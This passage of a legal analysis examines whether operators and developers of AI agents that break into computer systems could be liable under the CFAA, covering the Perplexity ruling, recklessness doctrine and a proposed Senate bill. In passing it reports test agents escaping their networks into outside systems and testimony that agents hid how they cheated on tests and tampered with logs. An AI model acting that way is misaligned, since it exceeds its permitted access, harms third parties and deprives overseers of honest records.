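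The decision is narrow. The panel did not consider whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had suffered the loss the statute requires. It left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained entry, and whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law, such as tort. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds that the ruling came at an early stage and concerned only Amazon's likelihood of success, and that the suit continues in the trial court.

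Amazon asked for a rehearing. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, filed a supporting brief arguing that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for an agent's actions, as MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports. The court denied the request on 10 September, so the ruling stands, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

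### Who the user is when a laboratory runs its own agent

A laboratory that tests its own agent cannot point to customers, as Perplexity could, because its staff set the task and its own systems run the agent. Shumaker, a law firm, lists facts that could lead a court to a different result from the one in Perplexity's case: the provider's own infrastructure connects directly to the third party, the provider starts the activity itself, the agent works without a specific instruction from a user, the agent gets around technical restrictions, or the provider controls the credentials. Several of these facts are present in case A. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, likewise warns that agents which do not use a customer's computer as a relay carry more legal risk for their makers.

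The most natural reading of the decision is that the laboratory is the user, because it ran a tool that entered the stranger's system. The laboratory would find it hard to argue that nobody had accessed the system, or that the agent had done so on its own behalf.

But the laboratory could still say that it had not accessed the system intentionally. The panel had no reason to discuss that, because Perplexity's customers wanted the Assistant to go to Amazon. At the hearing in June, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia. The opinion contains no direct answer. If an agent is only a tool, though, a court has no obvious basis for treating its plans as the intent of the person using it. Perplexity's own argument would not help a prosecutor either, because it attributes to users what they directed the software to do, and the engineers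 in case A directed their agent to attack dummies.

For agents that companies sell to others, the decision moves the risk from developers to operators. In case B, where an office agent logs in to a supplier's system with a password from an old email, the small firm, not the software company, looks like the user. The firm's main protection is that it never meant the agent to log in. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the case alongside McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thinks developers will still face suits. He argues that a developer that does enough to help its users will cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor. He expects inconsistent judgments and high defence costs while courts work out where that line is.

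### What prosecutors have to prove, and what they have been told

The Justice Department's rules for CFAA charges are stricter than the statute. Its *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors last updated in May 2022, allows a charge of access without authorization only if three conditions hold: nobody with the power to give permission had authorized the defendant to use the computer under any circumstances; the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized; and the prosecution would serve the department's goals, such as protecting the confidentiality of stored information. The policy covers (a)(2), (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C), but not (a)(5)(A), which does not require access.

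The Justice Department suggests several ways to prove what a defendant knew. He may have encountered technology designed to keep him out, received a clear message that he had no permission, or said or done something that revealed his knowledge. Such evidence works well against human intruders, who see the password prompt themselves. When an agent encounters a password prompt, the only trace may be a line in a log that no employee has read. A prosecutor has a much stronger case if someone did read it, understood that the agent was inside a stranger's system and let it continue, because a person then chose to stay in.

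Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first organization whose agent broke out could say it had not known this was possible. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argued, a company that lets it happen again has acted at least knowingly. He acknowledged that applying the CFAA to agents could be complicated.

Kajunju is right that nobody running a capable hacking agent can now claim to be surprised that it might gain unauthorized access. But Anthropic found such access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. A laboratory that has read those figures knows there is a risk, yet would expect no break-in on any particular run. Awareness of a risk is part of recklessness, but knowledge in the Model Penal Code's sense requires practical certainty of the result. General awareness of what agents can do would also not satisfy the charging policy, which requires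 the defendant to have known the facts that made the particular access unauthorized.

His argument is stronger when the warnings are specific. A laboratory that has seen its agents escape the test network, and restarts them without closing the route they used, knows much more than one that has read about another company's accident. If the danger were obvious enough, a jury might even conclude that someone at the laboratory knew what would happen. Most warnings will not be enough to prove that knowledge, and they would be far more useful to a prosecutor if the access element required only recklessness.

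The charging policy is guidance, not law, so defendants cannot enforce it in court, and it does not bind a company that sues over a break-in. Parts of it also favour prosecution. The department's reasons to bring a case include the need for deterrence in a new area of crime or against a novel technique, and the use of agents arguably qualifies as both. The policy also tells prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. Before charging anyone, they must consult the computer crime section where Bailey used to work.

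On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA, the federal identity-fraud and wire-fraud laws, and other criminal laws against people who use AI to illegally access or damage computers, or who use AI during such access to further another crime. It gives the example of "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

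A president can tell prosecutors which cases to put first, but he cannot remove an element from an offence, and section 4 of this order applies only to access that is already illegal. The order may make an investigation more likely, but Cohen and colleagues overstate its effect when they suggest that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The president signed the order more than a month before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins, and its wording describes people who use AI to commit crimes. That description fits an operator who sends an agent to steal a competitor's files, but it does not obviously fit the laboratory in case A, which used its agent to attack dummy targets.

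## What it means to be reckless about software that chooses its own actions

If recklessness about the entry were enough for liability, the laboratory in case A could no longer defend itself by saying that nobody there meant the agent to enter a stranger's system. A trial would be about what the staff knew of the danger and why they went ahead. Lawyers developed the idea of recklessness for people such as drivers and gun owners, who mostly create one risk at a time, but a laboratory may start tens of thousands of agent runs, each very unlikely to harm anyone.

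### The definition and its parts

Under § 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless about an element of an offence if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the element exists or will result from his conduct. Disregarding the risk must also be "a gross deviation from the standard of conduct" of a law-abiding person in his situation, considering what he was doing and why, and what he knew. The prosecutor has to prove all of this, including that the defendant was aware of the risk.

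The Model Penal Code is not federal law, but it requires at least recklessness when a criminal statute does not specify a mental element. A bill's sponsor could therefore present a recklessness standard as the ordinary minimum for a crime rather than a special rule for AI companies.

The leading case on awareness is *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about prison officials. Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, alleged that another inmate beat and raped her after officials moved her to a penitentiary with a history of assaults. The Court adopted a test from criminal law, holding that the officials could be liable only if they knew of a substantial risk and failed to take reasonable measures against it. It refused to extend liability to officials who merely should have known. A jury may infer that an official knew of a danger because it was obvious, but an official who proves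 he was unaware of it is not liable. An engineer who says it never occurred to him that an agent built for hacking might hack the wrong target would have trouble persuading a jury.

A person can also be reckless about a circumstance, such as how other people will understand his words. In 2023 the Supreme Court vacated the conviction of a man who sent online messages to the musician Coles Whalen. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Counterman v. Colorado* quotes the holding that the state must show he "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would take the messages as threatening violence. In hacking law, the relevant circumstance is the lack of permission. An operator who fully expects his agent to log in to a supplier's system might ignore the risk that the agent isn't allowed to.

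Civil law defines recklessness more loosely. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), a dispute under the credit-reporting laws, the Supreme Court treated a company as reckless if it ran an unjustifiably high risk that it knew about or that was so obvious it should have known. The Court noted that criminal recklessness also requires the offender to be aware of the risk. The difference matters for the CFAA because the same words define the crime and the civil claim. If Congress wrote "recklessly" without defining it, a company suing over a break-in would probably argue for the looser meaning. The defendant could answer that the plaintiff must prove a violation of a criminal statute, so the word must have its criminal meaning. The defendant has the better argument, but Congress could settle the point with a one-sentence definition.

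### Which risk the person must know about

Someone who starts an agent might know that agents sometimes hack, that his own agent does, or that tonight's run will. Practical certainty about tonight's run would count as knowledge, while general awareness that agents sometimes hack is probably not enough even for recklessness. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, applied the *Farmer* test in another case and held that the plaintiff must show that the defendant "actually knew that his conduct" put the plaintiff at substantial risk of serious harm. By that standard, an operator who has read about the Hugging Face incident is reckless only if he also realised that the agent he was about to start, with the tools and connections he had given it, might do something similar. The same requirement applies to Kajunju's argument that repeated incidents put everyone on notice.

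An operator can be reckless without foreseeing who the victim will be. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Farmer* that officials who know inmates are in danger cannot escape liability by saying they did not expect the particular attacker. By the same reasoning, an engineer who knows that his agent tends to leave its test network cannot excuse himself by saying he never expected it to reach Hugging Face.

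Dog owners are a closer comparison than prison officials, because a dog, like a software agent, chooses its own actions. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, discusses *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of a California apartment building. Knoller had been warned repeatedly. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 incidents, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. She still walked them through the building without muzzles. A jury convicted her of murder and manslaughter. The California Supreme Court held that the murder charge required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life, which is a stricter test than ordinary recklessness. But a prosecutor in a case about a software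 agent would want the same kind of evidence, because it concerned what these two dogs had done and what their owner had heard about them.

An agent's behaviour is harder to predict than a dog's because the agent can change overnight. A developer may update the model, or an operator may give the agent a new tool or more passwords. The agent's earlier record, good or bad, is then a weaker guide to what it will do. A prosecutor would have to show that the defendant knew enough about the configuration that caused the harm.

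The test cases differ in how aware the people involved were of the risk. In case A, the engineers believed that their network was closed. If they honestly thought there was no way out, they did not disregard a known risk, however careless they were about checking. In case B, nobody at the small firm had thought about hacking. In case C, the volunteer knew that strangers used his framework but knew nothing about the operator or the job. The penetration tester in case D is the most likely to count as reckless, because he set an agent to break into whatever it was told to attack and knew that it had no permission to enter some nearby systems. It would help him if the agent had stayed within its written scope in many earlier jobs.

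### When the value of the work justifies the risk

The Model Penal Code sets no numerical threshold for a substantial risk. Hawaii's criminal code follows it here, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* describes it as impossible to specify precisely which risks a person may not ignore. The commentary quotes the Model Penal Code's reporter, who explained that taking even a substantial risk is not reckless if the person is serving a proper purpose. His example was a surgeon, who may perform a very dangerous operation if the patient has no safer chance.

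Laboratories have a similar argument for testing hacking agents. They need to know what a model can do before they release it, and a test that reveals a dangerous ability may prevent far more harm than it risks. But a good purpose justifies only the risks it requires. The value of surgery does not excuse a surgeon for using dirty instruments. In case A, the open connection contributed nothing to the test, which the engineers had designed for a closed network. If someone at the laboratory had known about the connection and left it open to save an afternoon's work, the value of the research would be no defence.

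Under *Farmer*, a reasonable response to a known danger is a defence even if the harm still happens. OpenAI's lawyers would rely on that, since the company spent two days tightening its controls before it resumed the tests in July. A jury would have to decide whether those repairs were a reasonable response to agents that had already shown they could get past the company's controls. The jurors would have to judge the repairs by what the staff knew when they restarted the tests, so the agents' escape a day later would not settle the question.

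Taking an unjustified risk is reckless only if ignoring the risk was a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do. Just Security describes how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto's fuel tank killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. The acquittal suggests that jurors may also hesitate to convict a laboratory whose agent copied some files, particularly while there is no long-settled practice for testing agents. As laboratories agree on basic precautions, prosecutors will find it easier to show that a company that did not take them deviated grossly.

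### One run and fifty thousand runs

Suppose a laboratory plans 50,000 test runs and, in the past, one run in 10,000 has ended in an intrusion. An engineer starting a single run takes a 0.01 percent risk, which few jurors would call substantial. But the manager who approved all 50,000 runs should expect five intrusions. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion is about 99.3 percent (1 − 0.9999^50,000).

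A prosecutor would base the charge on all the runs together rather than on any single run. The *Model Penal Code* gives some support for this, because it defines conduct to include, "where relevant, a series of acts and omissions". That reading fits a manager who made one decision about 50,000 runs, but it fits badly when each run is made by a different person or firm. If 10,000 small firms each run an office agent once, they can expect one intrusion among them, but each has taken only a tiny risk. Only the company that sold them the agent can see the total risk.

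A 99.3 percent chance of an intrusion seems to make the manager practically certain that one will happen, which would mean he acted knowingly and not just recklessly. The law professor Kenneth Simons examined this kind of inference in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A builder who puts up enough skyscrapers knows that, statistically, a worker will eventually die. Most people think he is far less culpable than someone who knows that a particular act is about to kill a particular worker, and courts rarely treat him as a knowing killer. Simons defends this distinction because without it, anyone who did something slightly risky often enough would count as causing the harm knowingly, and every large delivery company would count as knowingly running people over. The figures in the example are good evidence that the manager was aware of a substantial risk, but they should not make him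 guilty of acting knowingly.

They don't show that the risk was unjustifiable either, because the benefits of the runs add up along with the dangers. If the laboratory learns enough from one run to justify its small risk, 50,000 equally useful runs justify 50,000 times that risk. The total matters if the laboratory learns less from later runs, or if one precaution protects them all. Suppose that an intrusion costs its victim $50,000 and that a thorough check of the test network's connections costs $20,000. For a single run, the expected harm is $5, which is too little to justify the check. For all 50,000 runs, it is $250,000, and a manager who knew these figures would find it hard to justify refusing to pay for the check.

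The 99.3 percent figure also depends on the runs being independent, and the real incidents suggest that they may not be. In all six of Anthropic's runs, the models had internet access because of a configuration mistake. Suppose the laboratory spreads its 50,000 runs evenly over 50 test networks, each network has a one in 100 chance of being mistakenly open to the internet, and an agent in an open network breaks into something in one run out of 100. The average is still one intrusion in 10,000 runs, so the laboratory should still expect five. But the chance of any intrusion falls to about 40 percent, because most of the time every network is closed. If one network is open, the laboratory should expect about ten intrusions from it. A 40 percent chance is still substantial, and in this case the manager could remove almost all of the risk by checking the connections.

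### Deliberately not finding out

A manager can avoid this calculation by never asking for the numbers. The Supreme Court explained when such ignorance counts as knowledge in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a French firm's fryer from one sold abroad, which had no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The appeals court had required only deliberate disregard of a known risk. The Supreme Court found that test for knowledge too lenient, but Pentalpha lost under the stricter one too.

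A laboratory is willfully blind if it strongly suspects that its agents are inside other people's systems and switches off the logs to avoid finding out, but not if its staff leave the logs unread because they are busy. If Congress adopted a recklessness standard, prosecutors would seldom need to prove willful blindness, because anyone who thinks a break-in is highly probable is already aware of a substantial risk.

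Willful blindness matters more under the current access element, where it helps prove knowledge mainly while an agent is running. A person can avoid learning that the agent has entered someone else's system. Before a run, however, the person can only predict whether the agent will do so, and knowledge of a future result requires practical certainty that it will happen.

### Whose awareness counts in a company

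A company has no mind, so prosecutors normally prove an employee's state of mind and attribute it to the firm. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, cites a 2009 decision against the tobacco company Philip Morris for the rule that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". The rule fits large laboratories poorly because the relevant knowledge may be split among employees. An on-call engineer may know that agents have reached a service they shouldn't have, a network administrator may know that the service connects to the internet, and a manager may know that the tests will resume on Monday. Someone who knew all three facts would know that a break-in was likely on Monday, but each employee may know only one.

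Some courts have let prosecutors combine what individual employees knew to prove what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank had not filed the required reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Other courts have been wary of this collective-knowledge doctrine. The Bank of New England jury also had to find that the bank had acted willfully, which jurors could do based on evidence that it was flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

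The doctrine of adding up what a company's employees know suits recklessness poorly, because recklessness requires someone to see a risk and decide to disregard it. If OpenAI's leaders had not grasped what the agents' messages meant, combining what the staff knew would attribute all the relevant information to the company without identifying anyone who consciously ran the risk. A prosecutor would do better to look for one person who had been told enough to see the risk. But that approach gives companies a reason to keep bad news from senior people, unless doing so counts as willful blindness.

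The law is stricter about requiring personal fault when the defendant is an individual executive. According to the Mondaq article, courts have held that due process generally forbids imprisoning someone merely for holding a responsible position. The responsible corporate officer doctrine is an important exception: officers can be guilty of misdemeanors under the food and drug laws without proof of intent or knowledge. The article suggests that legislatures could extend this doctrine to AI agents. That would get executives' attention, but it would be strict liability rather than a recklessness standard.

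Prosecutors may instead charge the person who was closest to the software. When an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, they found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the case as an example of blame falling on the closest human regardless of how much control that person had. In a laboratory, that person is likely to be the engineer who started the run or the one on call. But the strongest evidence of recklessness is the risk across all the runs, which the managers who approved them are more likely to see.

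### Whether human states of mind fit agents at all

Mukherjee and Chang think the problem is more basic than finding the right employee, because there may be no one with a guilty mind. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user wanted a report, the developer sold a general-purpose tool, and the software that did the copying cannot be a defendant.

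This is a serious problem for offences that require intent, but a smaller one for recklessness. A prosecutor can prove that Knoller was reckless without showing what her dogs intended, because the case is about her decision to take them into the hallway. Similarly, a prosecutor can focus on what a person knew before starting an agent, or on a decision to let it continue. The agent's unpredictability does not always help the defence, because someone who knows that he cannot predict what an agent will do with a set of passwords is aware of some danger in handing them over.

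One way to fill the gap would be to give AI systems legal personhood, which the European Parliament once recommended exploring. Critics answered that developers would use an artificial person to avoid liability, since it cannot go to jail and may have no money. Mukherjee and Chang reject personhood and propose that courts use a system's observable design as evidence about the people behind it. A court would treat how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicts the results of its actions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then use a diagram of who influenced what to help divide responsibility among developers, operators and users.

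Examining the software may help show what its owner was thinking. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) recalls an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not take off the top of a man's head to see what he intended. Investigators can inspect an algorithm, at least if they have access to it. The paper suggests that an algorithm's intent might be useful evidence of what its owner was thinking, but does not claim that the algorithm's intent is the owner's intent.

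The weak point is inferring a person's state of mind from the software. Design records can reveal a good deal about a developer who removed a model's refusals or decided against isolating a network, because those were human choices, but very little about the small firm in case B, which bought a finished product and could not have inspected its design. The software may also contain no evidence of foresight to examine, since Ashton notes that some learning algorithms never explicitly predict what their actions will cause. The Mondaq article quotes a scholar who expects an AI system's intent to be "mostly opaque".

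A company's safeguards are good evidence of whether it was careful, which is the test for negligence. Recklessness requires conscious disregard of a risk. A jury that convicts because the safeguards were poor, without finding that anyone knew they were poor, has ignored that requirement. Judges could make this error less likely by instructing jurors to treat the safeguards only as evidence of what particular people knew.

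Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors whose work the article cites, argue that because AI agents have no intentions, the law should hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards such as negligence or strict liability, which don't require awareness of the risk. This argument is persuasive for compensation, because the victim of a break-in has the same repair bill whether or not an engineer foresaw it, but it is less persuasive as a reason for prison. A "reason to know" standard would be a partial step toward an objective standard, since a person can have reason to know of a danger he never considered.

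## The proposed offence for those who run agents

Senators Hawley and Murphy want to add both recklessness and a version of "reason to know" to the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. The terms of the operator offence are harder to determine, because the fullest press account puts two mental elements into one sentence and leaves unclear whose recklessness counts.

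### How far the bill has got

Sources differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill or only announced plans to do so. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley announced plans to introduce it on 29 September. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* also describes plans. Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service dated 1 October, refers in its opening lines to announcing legislation. But Graham reported the same day that the senators had introduced the bill. Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), dated 10 October, says they had "put forward" a bill, which could mean either.

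A bill gets a number and an official text only when a senator formally introduces it. Without either to go by, it is safest to say only that the two senators have announced a bill, and any analysis of its wording has to rest on summaries. Unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

Readers can easily confuse it with the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, a separate bill that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced on 21 July. That name stands for the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

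### The sponsors' case

At the hearing on 30 September, Hawley compared agents with other products. He said that if a company recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. Liu quotes his summary in lay terms, "if you break it, you pay for it". Hawley also complained that AI executives admit their products are out of control but deny responsibility, while asking Congress for an exemption from antitrust law.

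He expects liability to make companies take more care, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the bill. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues more generally that liability gives companies a financial motive to look for risks before they release a product. Murphy focused on punishment, saying that hacking is a crime and that executives whose agents do damage might have to go to prison.

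These arguments support different laws. Hawley's maxim supports strict liability and compensation rather than a crime of recklessness, because a shopper who drops a vase by accident also has to pay for it. Murphy's argument does support a crime, but hacking is a crime largely because the hacker means to get in, and the bill would remove the requirement of intent. Hawley's examples are also about companies that make agents, and the sponsors have said much less about why a business that uses one should be prosecuted.

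Roll Call describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of his party. Two Republicans on his subcommittee, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, stressed competition with China. But the administration does not object to liability itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing law does that better than new rules would. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees. He told Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

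Weil's warning is persuasive for criminal law but goes too far if it includes civil claims. Ohm told the subcommittee that victims might already be able to sue for negligence or under product-liability law, though he expected "a lot of confusing case law". The sponsors therefore have a stronger case for filling a gap in the CFAA than for claiming that nobody can be liable.

### What the operator has to know

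In 葉's summary, an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if he knows that his agent will "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. The summary is a Chinese paraphrase, and an English text might differ in ways that change the outcome of cases.

The offence's scope depends most on the Chinese verb 會, which can mean "will", "can" or "is likely to". If the operator must know that the agent *will* do harm, he must be practically certain of it, and hardly anyone who runs an agent is. The manager who approves 50,000 test runs and expects five intrusions would probably escape liability, for the reasons Simons gave about builders and skyscrapers. On this reading the new offence would add little, because an operator who starts an agent he is certain will break into someone's system might already be guilty under the present law. A court could well treat that certainty as intent.

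If the operator only has to know that the agent *can* do harm, almost every operator who follows the news meets the requirement. Courts would then have to rely on the word "recklessly" to distinguish the guilty from everyone else.

It is also unclear how much of the offence "knowingly" would cover. Suppose the bill applies to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. A prosecutor would argue that the operator only has to know he is running an agent. The defence would argue that he must also know about the recklessness and the harm. In the Morris case, the appeals court held that "intentionally" applied to the access but not to the damage. But in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a man who used a false identity number had to know that it belonged to a real person, because courts ordinarily apply "knowingly" to everything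 that follows it in the definition of a crime. The defence would have the stronger argument unless Congress wrote the clause differently.

### Whether the agent has to be reckless

"Recklessly" could describe the agent, the operator's decision to run it, or conduct that would be reckless in a human. The difference matters in Case B, where a small firm's office agent logs in to a supplier's system with a password from an old email. Suppose the supplier pays a consultant $8,000 to investigate the login. The supplier has suffered a loss, so the firm's guilt depends on the mental element.

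Grammatically, "recklessly" describes the agent, because the agent causes the harm. The prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the agent itself was reckless and that the firm knew it would be. But the law does not recognise recklessness in software, and the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool and not a person.

A prosecutor who tried anyway would turn to the agent's written reasoning. In case B, the log might contain a note that the password probably belongs to somebody else but the user is waiting for an answer, or it might record only the login. The firm would be closer to guilt if the log contained the note, even though nobody there had read the log in either case.

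Such records may also be misleading or hard to understand. Painter told the senators that OpenAI's agents spent days hiding how they had cheated on their tests, and tried to interfere with logs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said researchers had already seen a model reason partly in something other than English, which people could not fully understand. Even a clear record can mislead. One of Anthropic's models had concluded that it was in a simulation. A person who honestly believed that would not be reckless, so an operator could be acquitted because of his agent's mistaken belief.

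### Whether the operator has to be reckless

Hawley's use of "reckless" suggests that he applies it to people. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that in a letter about the Hugging Face attack he called both OpenAI's test and its reported failure to contain the incident after discovering it "reckless". At the hearing he spoke of companies that make a product recklessly, and Roll Call summarises the operator offence as liability for reckless deployment.

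The prosecutor would then have to prove that the operator ran the agent and was aware of a substantial risk that it would get into systems it had no permission to enter. He would also have to prove the other parts of recklessness and that the hacking caused damage or loss, but not that anyone wanted the agent to get in. The word "knowingly" would protect very few people, mainly those who did not realise that a program they were using contained an agent.

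Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, as saying that someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. The owner did not intend the harm but knew it could happen. Nelson hesitated to call today's models tigers, and the comparison fits an office agent that handles invoices even less well, because a tiger's owner knows the animal is dangerous, while the person running the agent may not know it could do harm.

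In case B nobody at the firm had thought about hacking, so the firm is not guilty. It could be guilty if the agent had used a stray password a month earlier and the office manager had seen the log and ignored it. It could also be guilty if the seller had warned that the agent uses any password it finds and somebody at the firm had read the warning. Even then, the manager could say he thought the supplier had sent the password so customers could check their orders.

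### Whether a human would have been reckless

A court could also compare the agent with a hypothetical person, which would avoid an inquiry into the program's state of mind. The prosecutor would prove what the agent did and what information it had, and the jury would decide whether a human who acted that way would have been reckless. Ohm's exercise of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" makes the same kind of comparison.

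LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* criticises this way of thinking, which it calls the Fictive Approach, because courts that map an AI system's actions onto human ones may overlook real differences between them. One difference in Case B is background knowledge. A clerk who finds a supplier's password in an old email and uses it probably suspects that he isn't allowed to, but a clerk who has worked there for years might know that the supplier lets customers log in. The agent has the email but none of the knowledge people pick up by working in the office, so the jury would have to decide how much of that knowledge the imaginary clerk should have.

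If the jury finds that a clerk would have been reckless, the firm's guilt depends on what "knowingly" means. The firm is not guilty if it had to know that its agent behaves this way, but it is guilty if it only had to know that it was running an agent, even though nobody who works there ever thought of the crime. This second reading would resemble an employer's liability for its staff. But LawAI points out that employers are liable in that way only if the employee has committed a civil wrong, and a program can't commit one, so the operator would in substance face strict liability.

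Judging the operator's own decision is the best of these options. It matches what Hawley has said, and prosecutors could prove recklessness with familiar evidence such as emails, warnings and earlier incidents. Congress could make this meaning clear by moving the adverb, so that the crime is recklessly running an agent whose hacking causes harm. If Congress left the sentence ambiguous, the rule of lenity would push a court towards the reading that favoured the defendant, probably the one that requires knowledge of the harm.

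### The operator clause beside the present offence

The table compares the clause, as 葉 summarizes it, with § 1030(a)(5)(B).

| Requirement | § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Operator clause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Anyone | An operator of an AI agent | Narrower |
| Conduct | Entering a protected computer | Running an agent that hacks | Replaced |
| Permission | Entry without authorization | Implied by "hacking"; unclear whether exceeding authorized access is enough | Unclear |
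| Mental element for the entry | Intent | None stated | Dropped |
| Knowledge about the agent | None | The operator knows that it will, or can, recklessly cause harm | Added |
| Harm | Damage | Damage or loss | Wider |
| Recklessness about the harm | The defendant's own | The agent's, the operator's or an imaginary human's | Unclear |

An operator who never meant his agent to enter any computer system has a complete defence today. Under the proposed clause, his defence would depend on what he knew about the agent.

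The words "or loss" would matter in most of the 2026 incidents, because the agents left systems working. In case A, the money the stranger spent investigating would be enough harm, but the engineers would still have a defence, because they honestly believed the network was closed.

Congress already uses "damage or loss" in the CFAA's civil provision to describe who may sue. The phrase works less well in the definition of a crime, because the size of a loss depends partly on how the victim responds. One company that finds an intruder in its files hires investigators for a month, while another just changes a password. The loss also depends on whether the operator discloses the intrusion. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Whatever they then spent on investigating would count towards a loss, and they would have spent nothing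 if Anthropic had not told them.

The present definition of loss also fits the clause poorly, because it includes the cost of "responding to an offense" when there may be no offence until there is a loss. A court could avoid this problem by relying on the definition's broader words, which cover any reasonable cost to a victim. Defence lawyers would cite *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described damage and loss as technological harms such as corrupted files, and argue that an agent that only reads data causes neither. The definition's express mention of response costs is a good answer, but Congress could avoid the argument by defining loss for this offence and setting a minimum.

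### Penalties and enforcers

葉 mentions criminal and civil liability but gives no prison terms or fines. The closest guide is (B), which sets a maximum of one year in prison, or five for the listed harms. If sponsors copied that scale, an operator who never meant to break in would face the same punishment as an intruder who did. The usual view is that a person who intends a crime deserves more punishment than one who risks it, though sponsors might defend equal penalties by pointing to the damage an agent can do in a weekend.

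A court can fine a company but not imprison it, so Murphy's warning to executives depends on proof against individuals. The prosecutor would have to show that a particular executive knew enough about the agent and approved the run anyway. As summarized, the clause does not make executives guilty merely because of their position.

Victims could bring a civil claim, presumably under the CFAA's existing provision, which allows compensation and court orders. They would have to prove the same mental element as a prosecutor, but would only need to show that it was more likely than not. If their only qualifying harm was a loss of at least $5,000, they could recover only economic damages. In case B, the supplier's $8,000 loss would meet that threshold. Few companies would go to trial over that amount, but many would want a court order to keep the agent out.

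The bill would also give powers to the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of the states. Federal prosecutors can already bring CFAA charges, so only the states' role would be new. 葉's verb, 起訴, can mean either to prosecute or to sue, and here it probably means to sue. Congress already lets state attorneys general sue under federal laws on children's online privacy and on medical records. State officials do not ordinarily prosecute federal crimes, and a law that let them do so without the Justice Department's control would be open to the objection that it took executive power away from the president.

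Even a purely civil role would let states decide which cases to bring without being bound by the Justice Department's strict charging policy. Officials in all fifty states could ask courts to interpret "recklessly", and Alabama and California have already shown they are willing to pursue OpenAI under their own laws.

### Attempt and conspiracy

According to 葉, the enforcement powers would extend to operators and developers who attempt or conspire to commit CFAA offences. The CFAA already punishes attempt and conspiracy, so those rules would probably cover the new offence automatically if Congress listed it with the others. But an attempt normally requires purpose. A man who drives too fast and kills nobody has not attempted manslaughter. The Supreme Court noted in *Braxton v. United States* (1991) that attempted murder requires intent to kill, even though murder itself need not involve that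 intent.

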